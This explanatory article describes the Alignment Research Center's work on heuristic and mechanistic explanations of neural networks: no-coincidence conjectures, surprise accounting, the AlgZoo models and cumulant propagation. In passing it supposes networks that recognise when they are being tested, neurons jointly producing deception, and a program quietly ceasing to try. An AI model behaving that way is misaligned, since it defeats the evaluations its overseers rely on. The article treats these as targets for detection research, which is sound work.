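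The researchers first wrote this as a rule about G's estimates of its own output. If Π′ is a subset of the arguments in Π, then

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

In the example, once we know the digit for √101, our estimate is 90.5, and that is also our best guess of what our estimate will be after we see the digit for √102. A related rule requires that an estimate's error be uncorrelated with any other estimate made from the same arguments or fewer.

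A programmer could satisfy the rule by cheating, with a special case that detects expressions of the form G(Y | Π) and returns the current estimate. The rule also helps little in designing G, because even its simplest consequences involve G's own code.

So they tried replacing the outer guess with a real average over many similar problems. Let f(Y) be an estimate of Y, and let X be something easy to compute that might help predict Y. The estimate is X-accurate if

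E[(Y − f(Y)) · X] = 0

Suppose Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent draws from a bell curve. The estimate 3c₂ is right on average, but its error is 2c₁, so anyone who knows c₁ can predict the error. Requiring accuracy with respect to c₁ rules out this estimate. A mathematician can check this requirement directly, unlike the rule about G's own output. It failed in both problems the researchers tried it on.

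One was the average product of several variables that jointly follow a bell curve centered on zero. The answer is a sum over all the ways of pairing off the variables. For four variables,

E[Z₁Z₂Z₃Z₄] = c₁₂c₃₄ + c₁₃c₂₄ + c₁₄c₂₃

where c₁₂ is the covariance of Z₁ and Z₂, a measure of how closely they move together. For 20 variables, the sum has 654,729,075 terms.

A natural heuristic argument gives the sum of some of the terms. Suppose two such partial sums each cover m terms and share k of them. Adding them would count the shared terms twice. If we draw the covariances independently from a normal distribution, we can combine the partial sums accurately by multiplying each by m/(m + k) and adding the results.

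To use this formula, we need to know k. When shortcuts produce partial sums that cover exponentially many terms, there may be no practical way to count the overlap. The researchers proved that finding the accurate weighted combination is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check. They suspect that no other accurate combination is easier to find, and they left open whether a good approximation is always feasible.

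Their other problem was the permanent of a square table of numbers. To compute it, we choose one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiply the chosen entries, and add up these products over all possible choices. For a two-by-two table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc. Nobody knows a fast way to compute it for large tables.

The presumption of independence suggests three quick estimates. We can pick an entry from each row and ignore the columns, pick one from each column and ignore the rows, or pick entries from anywhere. For the two-by-two table, these give

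(a + b)(c + d)/2, (a + c)(b + d)/2 and (a + b + c + d)²/8

If we draw the entries from a normal distribution, the only weighted sum of the three estimates that is accurate with respect to all of them has weights 0.8, 0.8 and −0.4. For a table with 100 in one corner and 1 everywhere else, this sum gives about −369, although every entry is positive and the permanent is 101.

Another natural way to combine the estimates is to multiply the row and column estimates and divide by the whole-table estimate, which means presuming that the row and column requirements are independent. This gives about 8 here, which is a poor estimate but a possible one. However, the method is not accurate in the technical sense. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues concluded that accuracy was unlikely to be the right way to formalize their principle, and left the correct formalization as an open problem.

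### Outrageous coincidences

Even a perfect estimator would not help if networks behaved as they do for no reason. ARC bases its hope that reasons exist on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that when an apparently outrageous coincidence occurs in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, though not necessarily a proof.

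Heuristic arguments have had some encouraging successes. In 1853 Chebyshev noticed that primes with remainder 3 when divided by 4 tend to outnumber those with remainder 1. Mathematicians now have a heuristic explanation, but they can prove the pattern only by assuming strong, unproved forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns Gowers's idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which lose no information, so that every output comes from exactly one input. Consider such a circuit with 60 bits in and 60 bits out. Does any input that ends in twenty zeros produce an output that also ends in twenty zeros? About a trillion inputs (2⁴⁰) end that way. If the circuit scrambles its inputs like a random shuffle, each of them has about a one-in-a-million chance (2⁻²⁰) of producing such an output. We would expect about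 a million hits, and the chance of none at all is

(1 − 2⁻²⁰)^(2⁴⁰) ≈ e^(−2²⁰) ≈ 10^(−455,000)

Yet some circuits have no hits. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has none, because it turns twenty final zeros into twenty final ones.

The conjecture concerns reversible circuits on 3n bits, where a hit is an input ending in n zeros whose output also ends in n zeros. It says that some polynomial-time program V, given a circuit and a string of advice, can distinguish circuits with no hits from most random circuits. For every circuit with no hits, some advice of length polynomial in the circuit's size makes V accept. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept. If the conjecture is true, every circuit with no hits has some structure that V can recognize, and most random circuits lack such structure.

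ARC reached this version after simpler ones failed. One of those concerned circuits whose single output bit always equals 1. V could succeed on that version without any advice by running the circuit on a few random inputs, so the conjecture would have been true without requiring any explanation of the circuit. Natural kinds of random circuit also tend to give the same output for every input, so a constant output is unremarkable. In the reversible version, a tester would need about 2ⁿ tries to find a single hit, so for large n, failing to find one in testing is almost no evidence that none exist.

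The 99% matters too, because it lets V accept some circuits that have hits. If V had to reject all of them, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, a claim about short proofs that most computer scientists doubt. For example, a circuit that leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest without any pattern has about a 37% chance of having no hits. V has to accept the circuits of this kind that have none, and it has no obvious way to tell them from the others.

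ARC thinks that the conjecture, if true, probably cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has no hits just by luck. If the conjecture turned out to be false, ARC says it might lose faith that networks can be explained and change direction. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that a slightly weaker version, together with one plausible assumption, implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. Someone who accepted the assumption could therefore refute the conjecture by refuting any of the stronger versions.

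Reversible circuits are very different from neural networks, so Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose random neural networks as a setting for the conjecture instead. This requires a typical random network to give nearly independent outputs for different inputs, because otherwise "too unlikely to be chance" would have no clear meaning. They found that wide random networks meet this requirement exactly when their activation function is nonlinear and averages to zero over a Gaussian distribution.

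The common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, fails this test. Across many random ReLU networks, the signals from two unrelated inputs have a correlation of 1/π (about 0.32) after one layer, 0.49 after two, and 0.60 after three. A deep enough random network therefore treats all inputs nearly alike, much like the circuits with constant output. Subtracting a constant from ReLU's output so that it averages to zero keeps the signals from unrelated inputs uncorrelated.

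### Flukes

One objection is that some regularities are just luck. For any number written in binary, one of the 2^k strings of k bits matches its first k digits. If the number is algorithmically random, meaning roughly that no program can predict its digits, then the statement naming that string is true for no discoverable reason, no matter how unlikely it looked.

ARC replies by estimating how many coincidences to expect. Jacob Hilton considers possibilities that each take 10 bits to specify and should each occur 1% of the time. Ten bits can specify 1,024 possibilities, so about ten of them should occur by chance. The no-coincidence principle applies only when such events occur much more often than that. Christiano and colleagues made a similar calculation for mathematical statements. If a statement takes k bits to write and a good estimator gives it a probability far below 2^−k, it would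 be surprising for it to be true without a reason.

This test applies to the reversible circuits. ARC suggests building a random circuit from n² layers of n gates, with each gate acting on three bits. When n is 10, choosing the gates and wiring takes at most about 26,000 bits, so there are up to 2^26,000 circuits. The probability that a given circuit has no hits is e^(−2¹⁰), or about 2^(−1,477). Chance alone should therefore produce an enormous number of circuits with no hits, so the objection succeeds.

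When n is 20, specifying a circuit takes about 231,000 bits, but the chance of no hits has fallen to about 2^(−1,513,000), so we should expect no flukes. The number of bits needed to describe a circuit grows only a little faster than n³, while the improbability, measured in bits, grows exponentially. The objection therefore gets weaker as circuits get larger.

That calculation treats circuits as random shuffles, so it is itself a heuristic argument and open to revision. Christiano and colleagues also argue from experience that mathematicians have adequately explained most well-studied numerical patterns, at least informally, and that an inexplicable pattern would be famous enough to remember. This evidence depends on what mathematicians find convincing, because nobody has precisely defined what counts as an explanation.

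The researchers give the apparent consistency of the standard axioms of set theory as one possible counterexample. There are infinitely many possible proofs, and if each had some independent chance of reaching a contradiction, one almost certainly would. They sketch reasons why the axioms might be consistent anyway, but don't claim to have settled the matter.

The chances for a coincidence are harder to count in a trained network. A perceptron with 330,000 16-bit weights has more than 2^5,000,000 possible settings, and training picks one because it scores well. A score that would be astonishing in one random network might be unremarkable in the best of that many. Gowers's principle supports looking for a reason for the network's success only if the success is more surprising than this selection can explain, and even then the reason might be too hard to find. If the network did well on the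 training examples only because of selection, that is no reason to expect good behavior on the next input.

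## What counts as explaining a network

To find out why a network succeeds, we need a way to recognize an explanation. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a January 2026 article that accompanies a collection of tiny networks, proposes that explaining a trained network means producing a mechanistic estimate of its loss. A mechanistic estimate, ARC's newer name for the output of a heuristic explanation, is a number that a program deduces from the network's structure. Under this proposal, an explanation has to lead to the right number by the right kind of reasoning, but it doesn't have to teach anyone anything. The hard part is specifying which kinds of reasoning are allowed.

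### Deduction and sampling

Suppose a network takes n bits as input, and a crude heuristic argument estimates its average output as 0. We run the network on a hundred inputs and it outputs 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. According to *Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a mechanistic estimator with no other information should return 100/2^n, which is about 0.0001 for 20-bit inputs. As with the sum of 2²⁵⁶ numbers in the previous section, it corrects only for the cases it has checked. If the network always outputs 1, ARC believes that a short explanation exists, but the estimator can't return 1 until somebody supplies it.

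Sampling gives the better answer in that case. ARC accepts this drawback because a hundred identical outputs show only that there is probably some reason for them, not what the reason is. One possible reason is that the network recognizes when it is being tested.

A mechanistic estimator can still run the network. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of its inputs, although a crude argument predicts 50%. With 2^100 possible inputs, that gap is far too large to be chance, so some structure must be responsible. Perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and 49% of their 1,024 settings give 1. The explanation is then that the other 90 bits don't matter. Nothing further explains the 49%, so the estimator runs the circuit on all 1,024 settings and counts the 1s. If it can do only 512 runs, it counts the 1s in those and presumes that half of the remaining settings give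 1.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View* gives the example of estimating what share of the numbers up to 2^30, or about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. Suppose we check 1,000 of them and find that 540 do. Sampling gives an estimate of 54%. A mechanistic estimator might presume that half of all numbers do and that the result for one number is no evidence about any other. It would then correct only for the 1,000 numbers checked, which gives 50.000004%.

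If the presumption is right, the true share is typically within about 0.002 percentage points of half, while an estimate from a sample of 1,000 is typically off by 1.6 points. If it is wrong, the mechanistic estimate could be very inaccurate. Mathematicians can prove that about half of all numbers qualify, but nobody has proved that the results for different numbers are unrelated. ARC holds that if they are related, some argument would reveal the relation, and the estimator could take that argument into account.

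We could also pick the 1,000 numbers at random. *Competing with sampling* suggests that mechanistic methods can usually be recognized because they avoid random sampling, but concedes that this is not entirely correct. ARC objects to assuming, in any part of a calculation, that unchecked cases resemble checked ones. Under this rule, we can't assume that two neurons are correlated in general because they rise and fall together on a hundred inputs. We also can't build a complicated mathematical object from the weights, sample it a hundred times, and treat the result as its true average. Otherwise a method could still rely on sampling in its intermediate steps.

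*A Mike's-Eye View* also describes explanation more loosely, as breaking a large object into pieces that can't conspire. A single neuron can't deceive anyone, but studying a network one neuron at a time would miss any deception, because it would arise from how the neurons interact. The pieces therefore have to be unrelated to one another as well as simple.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", according to both essays. As a result, nobody can prove or refute its central conjecture that some mechanistic estimate can always match sampling with the same amount of computation. ARC's researchers have firm enough opinions about what counts as mechanistic to guide their own work, but those opinions are less useful to outsiders. For example, if a company announced a mechanistic estimate of its model's failure rate, a regulator would have no written standard for judging whether the estimate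 was mechanistic.

ARC compares how accurate an estimate is with how much computing it took. It uses a second measure to determine whether an explanation is complete.

### Surprise in bits

Surprise accounting measures how much luck we would still have to believe in after hearing an explanation. An event with probability p has log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a coin landing heads has 1 bit and a one-in-1,024 event has 10. The basic formula is

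total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation counts the places where something in it could have turned out differently. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the network's behavior still looks once we accept the explanation. These correspond to the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound, but unlike those, both are measured in bits, so we can add them. The total closely resembles the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians use to weigh a model's fit against its number of adjustable parameters.

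ARC illustrates the method with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes eight input bits. All eight bits feed both a top half and a bottom half. Each half passes them through four gates, then two, then one, with NOT gates scattered along the wires, and a final gate combines the two results. The circuit looks fairly random, but it outputs TRUE on every input.

Without an explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs could have given TRUE or FALSE. The result is as surprising as 256 coins all landing heads, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

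We then notice that the final gate is an OR. Specifying this takes 1 bit, because it could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs, so each TRUE now has only log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits of surprise. Over 256 inputs this comes to 106.25 bits, or 107.25 including the bit for the gate.

The NOT gates also follow a pattern: for each of the eight wires that enter the first layer of gates, exactly one of the two halves has a NOT gate, and for each of the seven pairs of wires after that, either both halves have one or neither does. Matching wires therefore always disagree at the start, and this negative correlation halves with each layer as long as we know of no pattern in the AND and OR gates. By the final gate it is −1/8, which raises the chance of TRUE from 75% to about 78%. Noticing the 15 pairs takes 15 bits and lowers the remaining surprise by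 15.08 bits, so the total falls by only 0.08 bits, to 107.17.

Finally, wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR. Stating this for the seven pairs takes 7 more bits. "Not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)", so swapping every AND with an OR while reversing every input also reverses the output. The bottom half therefore always computes the opposite of the top half, and "this or its opposite" is always true. No surprise remains, and the total is 1 + 15 + 7 = 23 bits. The pattern of NOT gates gave almost no benefit until we noticed the pattern of AND and OR gates, so a search that kept only patterns with an immediate benefit could easily have missed the best explanation.

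The 23-bit explanation is also a proof, but a good explanation doesn't have to be a proof. If a circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, ARC would not expect any explanation to do better than treating its output as random.

### When to stop looking

Without further information, we couldn't be sure that 23 bits was the lowest possible total. ARC's stopping rule compares the total with the amount of optimization that produced the behavior. Optimization can also be measured in bits, and choosing the best of 1,024 random candidates counts as 10 bits.

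The circuit's designer chose the top half at random, made the bottom half its negation, and joined the two with an OR gate. This fixed 23 yes-or-no features that would otherwise have been random. The explanation also accounts for 23 bits, so we have no reason to expect a better one, unless the design was accidentally redundant or some other pattern arose by luck.

Training selects a network from an enormous number of possibilities, and surprise accounting allows an explanation to include more luck when there was more selection. If the total surprise is far above the amount of optimization, we should keep looking for a better explanation. Nobody knows the exact amount of optimization for a trained network, but it can't exceed the number of bits in the weights. Even for a small perceptron that limit can be millions of bits, so the stopping rule is much harder to apply than it was for the circuit.

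The same comparison shows when a list of memorized answers counts as an explanation. Suppose a network has learned the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions. A lookup table fully explains its success in 1,000 bits. If the questions ask whether each number up to 1,000 is divisible by 7, and the network does the division, an explanation based on the division should take far fewer bits. If the answers are as arbitrary as coin flips, no explanation is shorter, and ARC considers the table good enough. The table doesn't help us predict the network's answer to question 1,001, but no other explanation would let us determine whether that answer was right.

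The totals depend on what we think could have happened instead. Counting 1 bit for noticing the OR gate assumes that an AND gate was equally likely. That is easy to accept if the circuit's designer picked gates at random. It is less clear how many bits to count for noticing that two trained weights are nearly equal, because we would have to know how widely they might have varied.

### AlgZoo

The networks in ARC's collection have between 8 and 1,408 weights and perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The ones that do this are the ones ARC has studied longest. They are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a short list of internal values h by the same rule at each step:

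h(new) = ReLU(A · h(old) + B · x)

Here x is the number just read, and A and B are tables of weights. After the last number, a third table converts h into a score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the network's answer. The input numbers are independent draws from a bell curve.

The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has ten weights and reads only two numbers, so it just has to find the smaller one. It fails about once in 13,000 tries. To see why, treat the two inputs, x₀ and x₁, as a point on a plane. The plane divides into six wedges that meet at the origin, and within each wedge the difference between the network's two scores follows a simple formula:

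difference = a · x₀ − b · x₁, with a and b both positive

The network's answer depends on whether this difference is positive or negative. In four of the wedges, the answer is right because the larger of a and b is the correct one. The other two wedges contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the right answer changes, so a and b need to be almost equal there. They agree to within about one part in 2,048, and this small mismatch tilts the boundary between the network's two answers slightly away from the line. About 1 in 2π × 2,048 inputs, or 1 in 13,000, fall between the boundary and the line, which is very close to the measured error rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to match the precision of this short calculation.

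The explanation has a total surprise of about 40 bits. Checking the signs of the ten weights, and whether four of them are larger than 1 in absolute value, takes 14 bits. Checking which coefficient is larger in each of four wedges takes 4 more, and the two near-equalities take 11 each. ARC thinks this total plausibly matches the optimization that went into the network, because training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. It therefore considers the network fully understood. The analysis also showed how to set every weight to 1 or −1 and get a network that is always right.

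The next network has 32 weights, reads three numbers, and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking every region separately is already a poor explanation at this size, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks. Their estimates were about as efficient as sampling, and they think they more or less understand the network, though they are less sure. A version they built by hand is right 99.99% of the time.

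The researchers could not fully explain the network with 432 weights. It reads ten numbers, keeps 16 internal values, and is right 95.3% of the time. They could describe only five of the 16 values. Three are based on the largest number so far, each with one of the last three numbers left out. The other two are roughly how far the latest number raised the maximum and how far it falls short of the maximum. Leaving a number out is useful because the maximum drops to the second-largest number if that number was the largest, and otherwise stays the same.

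Extending this idea, the researchers built a network by hand that has 22 internal values and is right 99% of the time, but they couldn't match most of the trained network's values to those in the handmade one. Most of the remaining 11 have dense connections with no obvious pattern. The descriptions of the five values are also approximate, and the researchers did not work out how the errors build up. They therefore had no adequate way to deduce the 95.3% figure from the weights.

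ARC says that estimating this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does would be a major breakthrough, and it expects full understanding to be even harder. In the August 2026 discussion under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano wrote that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. He presumably meant explaining them with a method that scales, since ARC had already explained the ten-weight network by hand.

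### Attempts by outsiders

ARC has invited others to find a method that estimates the accuracy of the 432-weight network as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. One close estimate could be luck, so ARC suggests adding random noise to the weights to make many altered copies and measuring the method's average error over them.

Two people posted partial accounts in the discussion under *AlgZoo*. One found a simple formula that predicts four of the internal values from the largest and second-largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared. It accounted for 99.2% of the variation in those values, but only about 95% on some subsets of the data. The commenter called this account far from complete by ARC's standards because they had only partly worked out how the weights produce the pattern and had not examined ten of the other internal values.

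Martin Keane found that the network is always right if every input except the largest two is set to zero, and that removing almost any internal value badly hurts its accuracy. In his account, the internal values trace a spiral as the network reads its input, and the angle along the spiral encodes the position of the second-largest number. A smaller adjustment handles whether that number comes before or after the largest. Another commenter asked him to turn this into a mechanistic estimate, deducing the correlations from the weights instead of just observing them. He replied that he was getting close, then worked out which ReLU steps are active at each point, which reduces the rest of the calculation to ordinary matrix multiplication. But he wasn't sure he had followed the brief, and he didn't estimate the network's accuracy.

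A commenter under *Returning to ARC* has claimed a complete solution. The commenter's tool, ATLAS, supposedly computes the network's exact accuracy, 0.953019, from its weights and shows that the network fails only when two numbers of neighboring rank are too close together. An AI model, Fable, wrote the summary of these results. The code is private, although the commenter offered to show it to ARC, and the claim seems to have no public confirmation. The project grew out of work on ARC's 2026 prize contest, which concerns random perceptrons, so a good contest result would not confirm the claim about AlgZoo.

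The summary gives some reason for doubt, because the computed and sampled accuracies it reports agree to six decimal places. At an accuracy near 95.3%, the typical sampling error is 0.21 divided by the square root of the number of samples, so agreement that close would normally take more than a hundred billion samples. ATLAS may have sorted the errors on one particular set of inputs into categories, which would automatically add up to the observed total. That would be a useful description of the errors, but not a deduction of how often they occur. The summary also doesn't compare the computation used with the computation sampling would need, a comparison that ARC's challenge requires.

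### Explanations that nobody can read

Most interpretability research aims to help people understand a network. For example, in Bau Lab's public puzzle *Max of List* (2026), contestants have to work out the algorithm learned by each of two small transformers that always find the largest number in a list. A good answer would be one that another person could follow. ARC wants an explanation that a program can use, even if no person can read it. It describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not as "interpretability".

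Human-readable explanations often name a small group of components, called a circuit, that accounts for most of a network's performance on a task, but networks that behave identically can have different circuits. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks to 100% accuracy at tracking whether the number of 1s in a string so far was odd or even. By the paper's chosen threshold, the smallest sufficient circuit had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The paper also compared GPT-2 with five models of the same design on identifying who receives something in a sentence. GPT-2 needed three attention components and each of the others needed two. If even tiny networks with perfect scores vary this much, each trained network may need its own explanation, which would be too many for people to write by hand.

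One objection is that an explanation nobody can read explains nothing. Another commenter under *Returning to ARC* made a version of this objection, saying that we couldn't find the rules of chess in such an explanation of a chess program. Christiano agreed that it would not teach a person the rules, but said it should let us predict how often the program wins from a given position, using less computation than playing many games. He said it should also help us find positions where the program plays badly, by identifying the assumptions its play depends on and then breaking them. If the program had stopped trying to win in certain games, the results would show a lower estimated chance of winning those games, though they would never include the word "trying". Nobody has produced such an explanation for a chess program, and Christiano expects the mechanistic part to be as hard as it is for a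 language model.

The objection is correct that nobody would understand the network in the ordinary sense. But a readable account can also leave out what we most want to know. ARC's researchers described five of the 432-weight network's internal values in plain words and built a more accurate network from the same idea, yet they still couldn't deduce how often the original network fails.

A more serious problem is how to tell whether an unreadable explanation is correct. A computer-generated proof can also be too long for anyone to read, but a short program can check every step. ARC does not require its estimators to check that their explanations are accurate. *Competing with sampling* describes a training process that tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. A program monitoring the training could record that the network was a lucky pick, but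 it could not give a short proof of this, so the estimator would have to accept the record without proof. ARC considers this acceptable if a program builds the explanation during training and the whole method is demonstrably accurate on average over many training runs. People who relied on such an explanation would be trusting the method that produced it, without being able to check the explanation itself.

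## Estimating average behavior without sampling

If we have to trust the method that produced an explanation, we need a way to tell good methods from bad ones. ARC tests a method by comparing it with sampling, and has shown that mechanistic methods can pass this test for certain networks with random weights.

### The matching sampling principle

Suppose we want the average output, E_x[M_θ(x)], of a network M with weights θ over random inputs x. If we average its outputs on 1/ε² sampled inputs, the expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output. An error tolerance of ε = 0.01 therefore takes 10,000 runs.

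A mechanistic estimator G has to do as well in the same time. Its inputs are θ, ε and the advice π, a description of the network's structure that may be about as long as θ itself. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* starts with a simple version of the conjecture. For every network design M there is an estimator G, and for every θ there is some advice π, such that for every ε:

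- G takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed for 1/ε² runs of the network.
- (G(θ, π, ε) − E_x[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² · Var_x[M_θ(x)]
- G is mechanistic.

This version is too easy to satisfy, because the advice can state the network's average output in a few dozen bits and G can copy it. The estimate would be fast and accurate, but it would not use the network's structure.

ARC's repair is to split the input into a context c and a remainder x. Someone writes the advice, and only then do we pick c at random and ask G for the average over x. The error limit becomes

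E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]]

In a language model, c could be the first half of a prompt and x the second half. If c is 100 bits long, it has about 10³⁰ possible values, each with its own average. The advice is too short to list all these averages, so advice that helps with most of them has to describe something they have in common.

The matching sampling principle requires accuracy only on average over c, because M might treat c as a computer program and run it on x. Advice written before c is chosen could not explain every possible program.

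The principle requires G only to match sampling, because some networks have little structure for G to exploit. For the previous section's circuit with ten relevant input bits, G's expected squared error after 512 runs is about a quarter of sampling's, a modest gain. ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks, because they have structure that sampling doesn't use.

The principle also covers more sophisticated sampling methods. Any such method is a program that takes random numbers and returns an estimate, so we can treat the whole program as M and its random numbers as x. The principle then implies that a mechanistic estimate can be about as accurate as the sampling method's, with a similar amount of computation. Wu and colleagues call the conjecture bold. They note, for example, that it implies we could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them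 play, by reasoning from the rules of chess and the strengths of each network's strategy.

### Cumulant propagation

The simplest test cases are networks with random weights, which have no structure for the advice to describe. We can treat all the weights as the context c, leave θ empty and use no advice. Wu and colleagues studied this case for multilayer perceptrons with L hidden layers and n neurons in every layer. The weights, like the inputs, are drawn independently from a normal distribution. The weights have variance 2/n, which keeps the signals about the same size from layer to layer.

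The estimator takes the weights of one network and estimates that network's average output over all inputs. Most theory of random networks instead fixes the input and averages over networks.

Cumulant propagation carries summary statistics called cumulants from layer to layer, without running the network on any input. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. A third-order cumulant is the average product of three quantities' deviations from their means, and higher orders follow a more complicated formula. If the quantities jointly follow a bell curve, every cumulant above the second order is zero, so the higher cumulants measure how far a distribution is from a bell curve.

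The version that tracks only means μ and covariances Σ is the easiest to follow. At the input, all means are 0, all variances are 1 and all covariances are 0. Multiplying by a table of weights W changes them to

Wμ and WΣWᵀ

where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. This step is exact.

The method makes an approximation when the network applies ReLU. Each neuron's input is a weighted sum of n numbers, and such sums tend to follow a normal distribution when n is large, so the method treats each input as exactly normal. Standard formulas then give the mean and variance of each neuron's output.

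For the covariance between two neurons, the method replaces ReLU with its Hermite expansion. This is a sum of a constant, a straight line, a parabola and so on, which fits ReLU most closely where the signal is most likely to fall. If C is the covariance of the signals entering neurons i and j, the covariance of their outputs is

s_i · s_j · C + ½ · t_i · t_j · C² + …

where s is the average slope of ReLU over a neuron's signals and t is its average curvature. The average slope is just the probability that the signal is positive. The method keeps only the term with C, moves on to the next layer, and finally returns the means of the outputs.

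### A small example

Take a neuron with two inputs and weights 0.6 and 0.8. Its signal z = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ has mean 0 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. After ReLU,

mean = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399
mean square = 1/2
variance = 0.5 − 0.159 = 0.341

These values are exact. Sampling would need about 21,000 runs to bring its typical error in the mean down to 1%.

The Hermite expansion for this neuron begins

ReLU(z) ≈ 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1)

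If a second neuron's signal also has variance 1, and its correlation with z is ρ, then the covariance of the two outputs is

0.25ρ + 0.080ρ² + 0.007ρ⁴ + …

In a random network 256 wide, the correlation ρ between two different neurons is typically around 1/16, so estimating the covariance of their ReLU outputs as 0.25ρ gives a value only about 2% too low. But a neuron's correlation with itself is 1, so the same approximation gives a variance of 0.25 when the true value is 0.341. Widening the network doesn't reduce that error, so the method has to calculate variances separately.

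Approximating signals with a bell curve introduces an error in the next layer. If the second neuron has weights 0.8 and −0.6, its signal is independent of the first neuron's. A neuron in the next layer subtracts the second output from the first, so its signal has mean 0 and variance 0.682. If that signal followed a bell curve, its mean after ReLU would be 0.329. The true mean is 0.282, so the estimate is 17% too high. The signal is far from a bell curve, partly because it is exactly zero a quarter of the time. Correcting for its fourth-order cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.313. If the neuron summed hundreds of terms instead of two, its signal would be much closer to a bell curve and the error would be much smaller.

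### Two theorems

Let K be the highest order of cumulant that the method tracks. Wu and colleagues proved that the squared error, averaged over random weights, shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^K as the width n grows. The running time of the basic version grows as n^(K+1), because the method multiplies K-dimensional tables by the weights. To reach a given tolerance ε, we choose the smallest K with 1/n^K at most ε².

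| Method | Time to reach squared error of order ε² |
|---|---|
| Sampling | n²/ε² |
| Basic cumulant propagation | n²/ε² |
| Factorized cumulant propagation | n/ε², if ε² is at most of order 1/n² |

The basic method therefore takes as long as sampling, and the factorized method is n times faster. It is faster because it stores tables of third and higher order in a form that needs n times fewer numbers, and it can keep them in that form throughout the calculation.

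For some tolerances the gain is larger than the theorem guarantees. Suppose n is 256 and ε² is 1/n³, so sampling needs about 17 million runs. Each run takes about n² operations, so sampling takes about n⁵ in total. The factorized method can use K = 3, which takes about n³ operations. Because K has to be a whole number, a slightly smaller tolerance would require K = 4 and about n⁴ operations, reducing the gain from a factor of n² to a factor of n.

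The proofs require the depth to stay fixed as the width grows, and ε to shrink no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. They also require a polynomial activation function, which ReLU is not, although the researchers believe they could extend the proofs. The error limit applies to the average over random weights, so the estimate for a particular network could be much worse. Because the theorems leave out constant factors, we can't use them to determine how wide a network has to be before the method outperforms sampling.

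The guarantees depend on two adjustments. Wherever a neuron appears more than once in a cumulant, the method works with powers of its output, as in the separate calculation of variances above. When K is odd, it also tracks one number that summarizes the cumulants of order K + 1, such as the layer's total variance when K = 1. Without these adjustments, the error in the researchers' tests stopped shrinking as the networks grew wider, and the method was no longer competitive with sampling.

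The method handles width better than depth. Based on an informal analysis, the researchers conjecture that its squared error grows in proportion to (L/n)^K, and their measurements roughly agree. With K = 4, doubling the number of layers would then multiply the error by 16. The error from sampling doesn't grow with depth.

### Tests on real networks

Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers, using values of K from 1 to 4. They averaged their results over five random networks and found the true answers by running each network on about 17 billion inputs.

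At width 256 with two hidden layers, the factorized methods had a squared error around 1,000 times lower than sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, their error was around 10 to 100 times lower. With eight, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. They also did badly on narrow networks, where tracking more cumulants sometimes made the estimate worse. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random draws, improved on plain sampling by at most a factor of about 10.

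These comparisons count arithmetic operations rather than running time. The tables of cumulants are symmetric, so many entries repeat, and the researchers left the repeated work out of the count even though their software still did it. The software also spent most of its time on a small share of the operations, which it handled inefficiently. In running time, the method still beat sampling on networks with two hidden layers, but ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that it often lost in other cases. The researchers expect better software to close most of the gap.

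They found similar results for two smoother activation functions, GELU and tanh. They had no exact formula for these functions' averages over bell curves, so they estimated them from the function's values at 100 fixed points. They concede that this step is arguably not mechanistic. It affects only functions of a single variable, but it shows how quickly the lack of a definition of "mechanistic" causes problems.

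One test of rare events replaced the last ReLU with a step function that outputs 1 when the signal exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of an unusually large signal. With K = 3 in a network 256 wide, the method took about as much computation as running the network 5,695 times. Sampling with that much computation was useless for probabilities much below 1 in 5,695, but the method's typical error was still under 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller, or about 1 in 570,000. The method beat every alternative until the probability was nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1 in 5,695, beyond which no method did much better than guessing zero.

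The second-best method used sampling to estimate the mean, variance and third cumulant of the last signal, then calculated the probability of exceeding 3 from those. Calculating the cumulants from the weights therefore gave a better estimate than sampling them. A version that used only the sampled mean and variance did worse than the one that included the third cumulant. The rare event here is the far end of a nearly bell-shaped distribution, which cumulants describe well.

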